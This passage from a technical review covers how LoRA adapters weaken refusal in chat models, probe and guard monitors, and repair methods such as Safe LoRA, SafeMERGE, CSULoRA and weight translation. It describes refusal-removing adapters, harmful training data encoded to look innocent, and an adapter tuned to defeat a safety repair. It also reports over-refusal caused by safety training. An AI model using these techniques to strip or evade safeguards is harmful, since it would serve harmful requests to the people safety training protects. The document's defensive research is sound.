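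Detection depends heavily on the test. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a six-layer classifier, with less than 0.2% as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, on that model's internal states. It detected 98.5% of harmful examples in one dataset and 81.4% in each of two others. In the first dataset, 99.7% of the examples it flagged were harmful, compared with about 85% in the others. On harmful requests that use persuasion, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports 75% accuracy for a guard that reads Qwen2's internal states and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that reads the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) combines the two approaches by running a low-compute probe first and passing uncertain cases to a language model that needs more compute.

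Those results come from chat models, and monitors for robots have been less reliable. The table lists four robot monitors, but their rates are not directly comparable, because Srivastava and Aqlan's monitor checks for robots that ignore a changed instruction, while the others check for harm.

| Study | Monitor | Correctly flagged (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne and Balaji | Llama Guard 3, reading the instruction | 6 (implied), 33 (stated), 92 (blunt) | 0 |
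| Karne and Balaji | Probe on π0.5's internal states | 12 (implied), 16 (stated), 16 (blunt) | 2 |
| Srivastava and Aqlan | Probe for OpenVLA's current goal | 88 | 13 |
| Chen and colleagues | Separate model, reading image and instruction | 77 | 10 |

Human annotators recognised 82% of the implied requests as harmful, so the requests were not too ambiguous to judge. When Karne and Balaji lowered the text guards' thresholds, most guards stopped more than half of the implied-harm runs only when they also flagged about 10% of harmless robot instructions. Srivastava and Aqlan found that a probe using only the image and the instruction did about as well as the one inside OpenVLA. So although reading h takes little compute, it does not always improve detection. The separate model that Chen and colleagues used caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property.

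A guard head G can flag a request or trigger a stop, but it cannot make another head's output safe. If the shared network stays frozen, adding G does not change the action head's output A(h), so the robot receives the same action as before whenever G fails to flag a harmful request. When G does flag one, the system still needs a safe alternative, and cutting power to a gripper that is holding a bottle may not be safe. Training G together with the shared network could change the robot's actions by changing the shared weights, but G's objective does not include training A how to stop.

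Cartagena and Teixeira observed the same separation with tool calls. When they added rules outside the models to block forbidden calls, less private information leaked, but the models attempted those calls about as often as they did without the rules.

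## What a task adapter does to a safe base model

A chat model with a task adapter still writes text, so it can still decline a request. Many developers count on this when they take a model that already refuses harmful requests, freeze its weights and train an adapter for their own task, usually with LoRA. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected the settings of 49,982 adapters from the public repository Hugging Face, and about 96% used LoRA. Freezing the base model preserves the weights that safety training produced, but it does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests.

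### Frozen weights and preserved behaviour

In the toxic-gas example, the system refused whenever a simplified score was above zero. If a layer receives an internal state h, and r is some direction in the layer's output, that score is

score = r·Wh + r·BAh

The first term comes from the base weights and the second from the adapter. The table traces one harmful request through the base model with no adapter and with each of two adapters.

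| Adapter | From the base weights | From the adapter | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | Refuses |
| Summarising | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | Refuses |
| Coding | +1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 | Complies |

W is identical in all three rows, yet the model with the coding adapter answers the request. Detaching that adapter returns the score to +1.0.

The summarising adapter also lowers the score, but not by enough to change the response. If the user disguises the request so that its score from the base weights is only +0.5, the base model still refuses, but the summarising adapter lowers the score to −0.1 and the model complies. A model with an adapter can therefore refuse the blunt requests in a safety test and still be easier to jailbreak than the base model.

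Harmless training can lower the score because every example in a typical task dataset shows the model answering, and the training loss measures only how well it answers. The loss doesn't penalise changes in the adapter's effect along r, and a general push towards answering may even reduce it. A small change may be enough. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. If an adapter makes the opening of an answer more likely than the opening of a refusal, the rest of the answer tends to follow.

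This score is a linear simplification, because a real model has many layers with non-linear steps between them, and an adapter in an early layer changes the h that later layers receive. Refusal may also depend on more than one direction. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) estimated a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. After they trained Llama 3 8B on new tasks mixed with examples of refusal, the model mostly kept refusing even when they removed this direction. They conclude that preserving the base model's refusal direction is not a reliable sign of safe behaviour. A developer therefore has to test what the combined model writes.

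### Harmful and harmless training data

Some adapters weaken refusal because their training data teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on such data left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an attack success rate between 72% and 79% on three sets of harmful prompts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost most of its refusal. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which just 100 adversarial examples undid extensive safety training. Some adapters are published specifically to remove refusal, including five of 14 downloaded from Hugging Face for *You Snooze, You Lose*.

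More surprisingly, harmless data can also weaken refusal, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. According to Taraghi and colleagues, the study found that training all of a model's weights on harmless data could reduce safety, and that some methods that train few parameters might do more damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that purely harmless examples could compromise safety in instruction-tuned models.

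Later research has looked at which harmless examples reduce a model's safety when used for training. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 study by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal states or in the updates they caused. Training on those examples reduced safety. *Safety Offset Learning* starts from harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, pairs them with harmless answers, and studies when the model's new willingness to answer extends to harmful requests. The wrongly refused requests have refusal scores above zero. Training has to push those scores below zero, and may push the scores of nearby harmful requests below zero too. This is a risk for developers who train a model on such examples to reduce over-refusal.

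Reading the training data does not always reveal which kind it is. *Safety Offset Learning* describes attacks that encode harmful requests and answers so that each example looks innocent. Another attack uses only harmless requests, with responses that first refuse and then comply.

### Measurements of single adapters

Recent measurements show that a harmless adapter often reduces safety only slightly, and sometimes not at all. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained separate LoRA adapters for four tasks on each of four chat models. The tasks were school mathematics, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and true-or-false reading questions. They then gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judge the responses. The table shows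 the percentage of responses it judged harmful for the version of each adapter with the best task accuracy.

| Adapter | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

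For Llama 3.1 8B, the mathematics adapter raised the number of harmful responses from about 94 to 128, while the adapter for science with reasoning lowered it to about 67. All four adapters made the 1B model less safe. Qwen3 4B was the least safe model before adaptation, and three of its adapters reduced its harmful responses.

The two large jumps for the Qwen models with the multiple-choice adapter are probably measurement errors. Training on one-letter answers led the models to give similar answers to the safety prompts, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless responses as harmful. The low figures for true-or-false training need the same caution, because a one-word response to a harmful request may be harmless without being a refusal. In both cases the adapter damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, which is a different problem from lost safety.

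Even where the responses made sense, the safety result depended on the test. With the mathematics adapter, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the base model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Safety was also usually worst after the first or second pass through the training data and then improved, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues have no explanation for. This recovery means two studies of the same task can produce different results because one stopped training earlier.

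In a larger comparison, Taraghi and colleagues trained 235 versions of four chat models on harmless conversations. LoRA often preserved or improved safety, whereas methods that train an artificial prompt more often reduced it. The results also depended on the base model. Llama was comparatively stable across the methods, Qwen improved slightly, Gemma lost the most safety and Mistral varied the most. Overall averages did not show losses in particular categories, such as adult content. In a smaller experiment, training on code also tended to lower safety, but matched comparisons showed no significant difference between code and conversation.

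Truthfulness shows a similar pattern. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) trained adapters for healthcare, law and finance on three small models and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.531 out of 1 before adaptation. Its score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after healthcare or finance training, but by at most 0.016 after law training. The effect of a domain also depended on the model. Llama 3.2 1B became less truthful after healthcare training but slightly more truthful after law or finance training.

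*You Snooze, You Lose* reports much higher attack success rates. Across seven models with up to 72 billion parameters, domain adapters gave an average attack success rate of 69.8%, compared with 1.4% for adapters whose training also included safety examples. The paper deliberately used pre-trained models that had not learned to refuse, so that any safety had to come from the adapter. Most of its rates therefore do not measure a loss of safety.

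The paper's more relevant figure comes from domain adapters on an instruction-tuned model, where attack success averaged 54.1% over eight domains. This shows that the combination was unsafe. Working out how much of that the adapters caused would require the same model's rate without them. The figure is also hard to compare with the single-digit rates for Llama 3.1 8B, because *You Snooze, You Lose* included harmful prompts written to exploit each domain's expertise. It averaged three judges too, one of which searched for refusal phrases and gave much higher rates than the others. For one of the pre-trained models, that judge reported 90% where another reported 61%. (The paper's main subject is a way to repair such adapters by editing their weights.)

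### Training on one domain after another

These studies attached each adapter to an untouched base model. Developers can also train on one domain, keep the changed weights and continue with the next domain. In the simplified score, suppose that two adapters each contribute −0.6. Attached separately, each leaves the score at +0.4 and the model refuses. If a developer adds the first permanently to W, trains the second on top, and it also contributes −0.6, the score is

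1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2

and the model complies. Isolation prevents this accumulation. It does nothing about the coding adapter, which brings the score below zero by itself.

In a longer SafeAnchor experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on five domains instead of three, with 5,000 examples from each. The table gives the combined score for refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias after each domain.

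| After training on | Ordinary LoRA | Change from previous step | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.4 | – | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | −13.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | −16.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | −17.9 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | −10.9 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | −7.8 | 81.6 |

Only the first step measures the effect of a single adapter on an untouched base model. Isolating the adapters would not have prevented the 13.1-point loss at that step, which is already well beyond the paper's 5% tolerance, but it would have kept the medical training from affecting the legal and coding adapters. If each of those also lowered the score by about 13 points on its own, the base model would score about 78 with any one of the three adapters, compared with 43.6 for the model trained on all three domains in turn.

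That estimate is uncertain because the experiment did not attach the legal or coding adapter to the untouched base. Guo and colleagues describe the growing losses over the first three steps as compounding, meaning that earlier training makes later training more damaging. But the losses would also grow if they only added up and law and code were more harmful than medicine. All six orders of the three domains ended between 40.5 and 44.9, and we would also expect similar results if the losses added up. Researchers could test the two explanations by training each adapter once on the untouched base and once at its place in the sequence.

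To find the directions that training should avoid, SafeAnchor starts with 500 examples of safe responses and computes, for each one, the gradient g of the response's log-probability with respect to the adapter's parameters. Averaging the products of these gradients gives a matrix,

F = average of g gᵀ,

known as the empirical Fisher information. Its main eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change affects the safe responses most. On average, about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the total variation. SafeAnchor collects them in a matrix V and removes their part of each task gradient:

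g′ = g − VVᵀg

If the only safety direction were (1, 0) and the task gradient were (3, 4), training would use (0, 4). The method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety, penalises changes to the model's outputs on the safety examples, and recomputes V after each domain. It also measures the refusal rate after each domain and retrains briefly on safety examples if the rate has dropped by more than 5%. This retraining was triggered in only three of 15 training stages.

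Most of the benefit came from changing the gradients. The strict version of that rule raised the final safety score after three domains from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered average task performance from 62.7 to 58.3. Some directions that matter for safety therefore also matter for the tasks, which fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety has no linear subspace of its own. The complete method recovered most of the lost task performance, reaching 61.4. SafeAnchor could also help in a system with isolated adapters, since the first medical adapter lowered the safety score by 1.6 points with it and 13.1 without it.

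The size of the losses under ordinary training deserves some scepticism. The base model's score is the average of three parts that add up to 274.2, and refusal can contribute at most 100 of that. A model that stopped refusing but was otherwise unchanged would still score at least 58.1. After training on medicine, law and code, the model scored 43.6, so the training must also have made it much less truthful, much more biased or both. The truthfulness losses in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* were far smaller, although that study used other models and only one domain at a time.

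Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summarisation and science questions in all six orders, with adapter settings close to those of Guo and colleagues. Without protection, every order ended with a higher attack success rate than the base model's, which supports the finding that safety falls over a sequence of harmless tasks. However, the order mattered, and much of the variation appeared after the last task. Some of the damage at the end of a sequence may therefore come from the most recent adapter rather than from accumulation, and isolation would not remove that part.

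The two papers also seem to disagree about how safe Mistral was at the start. Guo and colleagues give it a safety score of 88.7, which implies a refusal rate of at least 66%. In the other study, adding examples of refusal lowered Mistral's attack success rate by an average of 51.1 percentage points relative to the base model, so the base model complied with at least 51% of the harmful requests. Different versions of Mistral or different judges might explain the discrepancy.

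The same training also increased over-refusal by 53.4 points on a difficult set of harmless prompts. SafeAnchor's safety score does not include over-refusal, so a model could do well on the score's refusal component by refusing too much.

Because adapters are isolated, a weak one affects only the requests that use it. Suppose a system has ten adapters, nine that leave the refusal rate for harmful requests at 95% and one that lowers it to 60%. The average across adapters is 91.5%, but a user who can choose the weak adapter, or phrase a request so that the router selects it, gets a model that refuses only 60% of harmful requests. Developers therefore need to test every combination of adapter and base model separately, and retest them all when they replace the base.

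## Repeating safety in every adapter

A developer who finds that an adapter weakens refusal can repair each adapter in the system. They can include safety examples in the task data during training. After training, they can correct an adapter's weights with a formula or use a separate network to generate a safe version of them. With all three methods, the developer must maintain many copies of the same safety behaviour.

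### Safety examples in every training set

The simplest method adds harmful requests with safe answers to the task data and trains the adapter on everything together:

loss = error on the task examples + error on the safety examples

The second term penalises the adapter if it makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) measured how many safety examples this takes. They trained a school-mathematics adapter and a biomedical adapter for each of four chat models, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' responses to harmful prompts. With the mathematics adapter, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 28.3% of the prompts when the training included no safety examples, 17.8% with 100 examples and 12.5% with 2,500. Accuracy in mathematics fell only from 78.2% to 77.4%.

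Adding safety examples did not work for the biomedical adapter for Llama 2 7B. Its rate was 12.5% without safety examples, 26.0% with 100 and 12.2% with 2,500. The 2,500 examples may have been too diluted, since they made up at most 1.2% of the biomedical data, compared with up to 28% of the mathematics data. But the same biomedical mixture worked well for the other three models.

An experiment in *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that the proportion of safety data matters. When Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, adding ten safety examples cut its attack success rate from 95.8% to 1.2%. When it was trained on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, adding ten safety examples cut the rate only from 86.7% to 80.0%. *Safe LoRA* presents this as a drawback of mixing in safety data, but ten examples in 50,000 is a very weak version of the method.

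The examples also have to suit the task. Fu and colleagues found that refusals learned in one task often failed in others, so a summarising adapter probably needs harmful documents to summarise as well as harmful questions. Too many refusal examples can make a model refuse harmless requests, as in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments.

### Correcting an adapter with a formula

Safe LoRA works on a finished adapter and needs no training data. It starts from two versions of the same model, usually the chat model and the pre-trained model that its developer built it from. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, it computes

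V = Wₐ − Wᵤ,

where Wₐ comes from the aligned model and Wᵤ from the unaligned one. V records what alignment training changed, and the method treats the directions of that change as safe. It then computes

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V. Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW = BA by C keeps mostly the part that lies in those directions. If the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA uses CΔW in place of ΔW. Otherwise it leaves the update alone.

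Suppose that alignment training changed a very small layer in only the first of its two output directions, by 0.5. An update of (1, 4) then becomes (0.5, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.24, which is below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so the correction goes ahead. An update of (4, 1) would become (2, 0), with a similarity of 0.97, so it stays as it was. (A true projection would turn (1, 4) into (1, 0). The formula for C is a faster approximation that also rescales the result.)

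Hsu and colleagues got their most dramatic result after training Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples alone. Correcting every layer brought the attack success rate down from 95.8% to 3.0%, exactly its original level, and returned the conversation score almost to its original level. This is also their least informative result, because the harmful examples taught no useful skill and deleting the adapter would have worked just as well.

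A better test mixed the same 100 examples with 1,000 examples of summarising dialogue. The task score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model and adapter | Summary score (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no adapter | 34.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, uncorrected | 50.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, Safe LoRA | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, no adapter | 28.7 | 6.4 |
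| Llama 3 8B, uncorrected | 49.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Safe LoRA | 49.0 | 10.3 |

The correction preserved nearly all of the summarising skill. It changed about 11% of the adapter's layers for Llama 2 and 35% for Llama 3. Mixing in ten safety examples did slightly better for Llama 3, with an attack success rate of 8.5%. This rate counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it probably overstates the harm.

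The quality of V depends on the aligned model used to compute it. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used Zephyr-7B as the aligned reference because Mistral-7B-Instruct gave poor results. V also contains everything else that the model learned in alignment training, such as how to follow instructions. Safe LoRA only limits how an adapter changes the model, so it cannot add a refusal that the aligned model never learned.

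### Choosing layers to merge

SafeMERGE uses the same cosine test but a different repair. Djuhera and colleagues first train one safety adapter on harmful requests with safe answers. Wherever the task adapter fails the test, they blend the two:

ΔW′ = αΔWₜ + (1 − α)ΔWₛ

Here ΔWₜ is the task adapter's update, ΔWₛ is the safety adapter's, and α sets the share of each. With α = 0.8, a failing layer's update becomes 80% task adapter and 20% safety adapter. A layer that passes keeps its task update unchanged. Unlike Safe LoRA, this method can add refusals that the original model lacked.

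The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to one set of prompts, DirectHarm. The mixed-data column shows results for adapters trained with 2,500 safety examples.

| Model and adapter | No adapter | Uncorrected | Mixed data | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, biomedical | 5.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
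| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | 11.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, mathematics | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, biomedical | 18.2 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biomedical | 14.2 | 20.2 | 13.1 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

SafeMERGE was at least as safe as the other two methods in every row. Its task accuracy was at most half a point below the uncorrected adapter's, and sometimes higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, accuracy in mathematics was 73.8% without an adapter, 78.2% with the uncorrected adapter and 78.5% after SafeMERGE. It merged 28 of 64 adapter layers for Llama 2 and 34 of 56 for the Qwen models.

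These results may be a little optimistic because Djuhera and colleagues compared values of τ and α using the same mathematics and DirectHarm scores they report as results. They did not test jailbreaks, and their main comparison leaves out over-refusal, which matters for a method that adds refusal training.

### The smallest change

A layer that fails the cosine test may still contain useful task information. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) removes layers whose update lies far from its projection, which discards any such information. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) instead gradually shrinks the suspicious parts of each update.

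A weight matrix has input directions and output directions. CSULoRA finds the main ones of each kind in V and uses them to split ΔW into four parts. The first part, ΔW₁, lies inside the main directions on both sides. Two parts lie inside on one side only, and the last lies outside on both. The method then looks for the update X that minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½(λ₂‖X₂‖² + λ₃‖X₃‖² + λ₄‖X₄‖²).

The first term keeps X close to the original adapter, and the rest penalises every part except the first. Because the four parts are orthogonal, each has its own solution. Setting the derivative for a penalised part k to zero gives Xₖ − ΔWₖ + λₖXₖ = 0, so

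X₁ = ΔW₁ and Xₖ = ΔWₖ / (1 + λₖ).

If Eₖ is the squared size of part k and E is the total, the penalty is λₖ = Eₖ / (E₁ + 0.05E). For an update whose parts have squared sizes 20, 10, 10 and 60, the denominator is 20 + 5 = 25, so the penalties on the last three parts are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.4. CSULoRA keeps all of the first part, 71% of the second and third, and 29% of the fourth. It then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

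Users don't have to choose a threshold, which mattered in the tests. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. They left Safe LoRA at its default threshold of 0.5.

| Adapter | Llama 3.2 3B: task score | Attack success (%) | Gemma 3 4B: task score | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
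| Uncorrected | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

Safe LoRA worked well for Gemma but not at all for Llama. CSULoRA worked for both, but lowered task performance on Llama by 3.8 points. The tests covered only two small models, and the judge again only searched for refusal phrases. The safety of the "closest safe update" in the paper's title also depends on how accurate V is, because the formula doesn't measure the model's behaviour.

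*You Snooze, You Lose* reports much less success with CSULoRA. On instruction-tuned models with adapters from eight professional fields, the method reduced average attack success only from 54.1% to 43.6%, and *Safe Pruning LoRA*'s method reduced it to 46.8%. Those adapters were trained on domain data with no deliberately unsafe examples. The results may differ because CSULoRA is better at removing the effect of explicitly harmful training than the subtler effect of ordinary training. The tests also used different judges and harmful prompts, and each paper found that its own method worked best.

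The same paper offers a reason why one reference direction might not suit every adapter. For each field, the researchers trained one adapter with safety examples and one without, then subtracted the two to isolate the change that made the adapter safe. The changes for different fields had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028. Some of this dissimilarity may be noise from separate training runs, and training several safe versions of the same adapter would show how much. On the broader question of whether safety has its own subspace, Mou and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues reached different results.

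### Generating a safe version

Neural weight translation, the method that *You Snooze, You Lose* proposes, learns a different correction for each adapter. Its inputs and outputs are adapter weights, and it works as follows:

1. For one base model, the researchers trained about 80 adapters, with roughly ten datasets for each of eight fields. They also trained a safe counterpart of each by adding safety examples to the same data.
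2. They used most of these pairs to train networks that take the weights of an unsafe adapter and predict those of its safe counterpart.
3. One network makes small, cautious changes, and another makes large ones. A gate looks at simple statistics of each matrix, such as its average and spread, and decides how to mix their outputs.
4. To repair a new adapter, a developer runs its weights through the finished translator. This needs neither the task data nor any safety data.

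If T₁ is the cautious network, T₂ the aggressive one and g the gate's value for a matrix W, the repaired matrix is

W′ = (1 − g)T₁(W) + gT₂(W).

Mixing the two networks worked much better than using either alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, average attack success was 73% for the untreated adapters, about 22% with either network and 7% with the mixture. The aggressive network lowered accuracy on questions from the adapters' own fields by 34 points, and the mixture lowered it by 9.

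Across seven models, the mixture reduced average attack success from 70% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Training with safety examples from the start was much safer and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The translator was also weaker on the largest models, where attack success remained at 21% for Llama 3.1 70B and 23% for Qwen2.5 72B. When the researchers left a whole field out of the translator's training, Llama Guard's rate for that field rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points, so the method also works on unfamiliar subjects.

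It carried over less well to other people's adapters. On 14 adapters from Hugging Face, the share of coherent harmful responses fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two became slightly worse. Of 1,000 responses, 207 changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful.

The researchers built these translators for pre-trained models, so a chat model would need its own, trained on pairs made for that model.

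### Maintaining 100 adapters

Suppose a company runs 100 adapters on one 7-billion-parameter chat model and decides that the system must no longer help anyone find a private person's home address, whichever adapter is active. Assume for now that the company made all the adapters and still has their training data.

| Method | What the company makes once | What it does to the adapters |
|---|---|---|
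| Mixed data | New safety examples, preferably in the form of each task | Retrains all 100 |
| Safe LoRA or CSULoRA | A chat model that follows the new rule, and a new V | Corrects all 100 and checks that each still works on the new model |
| SafeMERGE | One new safety adapter | Repeats the merge for all 100 |
| Weight translation | About 80 new safe counterparts and a new translator | Translates all 100 |

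With every method, the company then has to retest all 100 adapters. *You Snooze, You Lose* used 1,760 test prompts for each configuration, so testing every adapter the same way would require 176,000 responses for a single policy change. The company also has to keep the uncorrected adapters, because Safe LoRA and CSULoRA would shrink an already corrected adapter again.

In the paper, training one adapter with a safety term took 1,033 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B, so retraining 100 would take roughly 29 hours on the same machine. For Llama 3.1 70B, one adapter took 9,418 seconds, so 100 would take about 11 days. Translating one adapter for the 7B model took 565 seconds, or about 16 hours for 100, but the company would first have to train the 80 new safe counterparts, which would take another 23 hours at the same rate as before. A company that has all its data would therefore need more computing to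 translate its adapters than to retrain them. The advantage of translation is that many companies using the same base model could share one translator.

The formula-based corrections need very little computing. Hsu and colleagues report that calculating C takes less than a hundredth of a second. But Safe LoRA and CSULoRA depend on an aligned model that already follows the new rule, and changing that model leaves all 100 adapters running on weights they were not trained with.

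SafeMERGE looks the easiest to maintain because only one safety adapter needs retraining, but its cosine test compares the task adapter with V, which does not reflect the new rule. An adapter whose layers all pass the test receives nothing from the new safety adapter, so it would keep helping people find addresses. Even in a layer that fails, the safety adapter contributes only about 20% to 30% of the blend. Djuhera and colleagues did not test whether that is enough to teach a rule the chat model never had.

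### Whether the copies stay consistent

The same safety data can produce different results in different adapters. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 had a harmful-response rate of 7.5% with the mathematics adapter and 12.2% with the biomedical one, although both used the same 2,500 safety examples. With SafeMERGE, the two adapters' rates differed by at most one percentage point for every model.

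Equal rates would still not mean equal behaviour, because two adapters can fail on different requests. If five adapters each answered 10% of harmful requests and their failures were independent, at least one of them would answer

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

of those requests. Real failures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a user who can switch adapters could still get more harmful answers than any single rate suggests. Copies can also differ for practical reasons, for example if the company has retrained 60 adapters and the other 40 still follow the old policy. They are therefore unlikely to stay consistent without regular testing of the whole collection.

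No published study appears to set one safety standard for a large collection of adapters on the same base model and report how many meet it, before or after a policy change. The closest experiments are much smaller or report averages. *You Snooze, You Lose* gave the same general set of harmful prompts to held-out adapters from all eight fields, but its headline results are averages. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) considers whether an organisation should deploy, block or patch each public model it reuses. Its models are hand-picked, fine-tuned versions of small base models, typically three or four for each base.

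### Adapters made by third parties

The 100-adapter estimate assumed that the company controlled every adapter. If it downloaded 30 of them, it probably cannot retrain those with safety examples, because it does not have their task data. It could correct or translate them, but only if it knows exactly which base model each one was made for. That information is often unreliable or easy to overlook. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a random sample of 80 public adapters that came up in searches for particular base models. Only six passed a compatibility check for the intended model. Among those that loaded, 66% were for a different base. Many of these would work on the right base, but a correction calculated for the wrong one could damage an adapter or leave it unsafe.

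A company can apply a correction to every adapter it loads, but this protects only its own system. If the publisher never updates the original, anyone else who downloads it gets the uncorrected version. Publishers who deliberately remove refusal have no reason to accept a correction.

A publisher could design an adapter to defeat the repair. *You Snooze, You Lose* tests this by using a copy of the translator to adjust a harmful adapter until translation would largely restore its original effect. After translation, the model answered 85.0% of harmful requests with the adjusted adapter, compared with 2.5% with the unadjusted one.

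## One safety adapter for every task

A developer can train one safety adapter and use it with every task instead of repairing each task adapter. Task training can start from the safety adapter, so that each task adapter inherits its safety behaviour. The developer can also train the safety and task adapters separately and combine them afterwards, or add a gate that sets the safety adapter's strength for each prompt.

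### Starting each task from the safety adapter

*LoRI* (LoRA with reduced interference) limits which of an adapter's numbers training can change. In the update BA, it fills A with random values and never trains it. It trains B once without restriction and records which 10% of its entries, across all layers, end up largest. It then resets B to zero and trains again, changing only those entries. For Llama 3 8B, this leaves 4.4 million trainable numbers, compared with 84 million in an ordinary adapter of the same rank and 44 million in a dense version that trains all of B.

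To carry safety into several tasks, the developer trains an adapter on safety data, copies it for each task and continues training each copy on its task. Training on a task changes only that task's own 10% of entries, so most of the entries set during safety training stay the same. *LoRI* reports that the selections for different tasks overlap by about 1% on average. If that is a share of all the entries in B, it is about what chance would produce, because two random selections of 10% would have 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the entries in common. Training on a task could then still change a tenth of the entries set during safety training.

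The researchers trained the safety adapter on ordinary instructions plus 2,000 safety examples and measured its refusal rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. They then continued training on language understanding, mathematics or code. Ordinary LoRA lost much of its safety training, especially after language understanding, which had about 170,000 examples. The 90% sparse version of LoRI lost the least. It even refused more often than a dense LoRI adapter trained on safety alone, which refused 92.8% of the requests. *LoRI* plots the results after task training without printing the values, so readers can rank the methods more reliably than they can estimate how much each one lost. The sparse version was generally somewhat worse at the tasks than the dense one.

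This arrangement saves less work than it seems to, because each task ends up with its own altered copy of the safety adapter. A company with 100 task adapters that adopts a new rule would retrain the safety adapter once, then repeat the task training for all 100.

*LoRI* also tested a simpler arrangement, which merges a finished safety adapter with finished adapters for the three tasks. The best merged version of Llama 3 8B refused 86.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 92.8% for the safety adapter alone, so the share of requests not refused nearly doubled, from 7.2% to 13.4%. The paper describes this as insufficient where safety requirements are strict, and therefore recommends starting from the safety adapter. With Mistral 7B, one merging rule reached a refusal rate of 89.1%, compared with 94.7% for the safety adapter alone.

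The drop is informative because LoRI's merged adapters barely overlap. Each has its own random A, and two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the adapters' updates are nearly orthogonal. This helped greatly with code but much less with refusal. The merged LoRI model solved 62.2% of programming problems within ten attempts, compared with 22.3% for ordinary adapters merged in the same way. On refusal, the ordinary adapters reached 84.4%.

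Some of the lost refusals may come from dilution rather than interference, because the merge ran every adapter at 0.4 of its strength. Testing the safety adapter alone at that strength would show how many. When task training starts from the safety adapter, orthogonality does not separate safety from the task, because both use the same matrix A and differ only in which entries of matrix B they use.

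### Combining separately trained adapters

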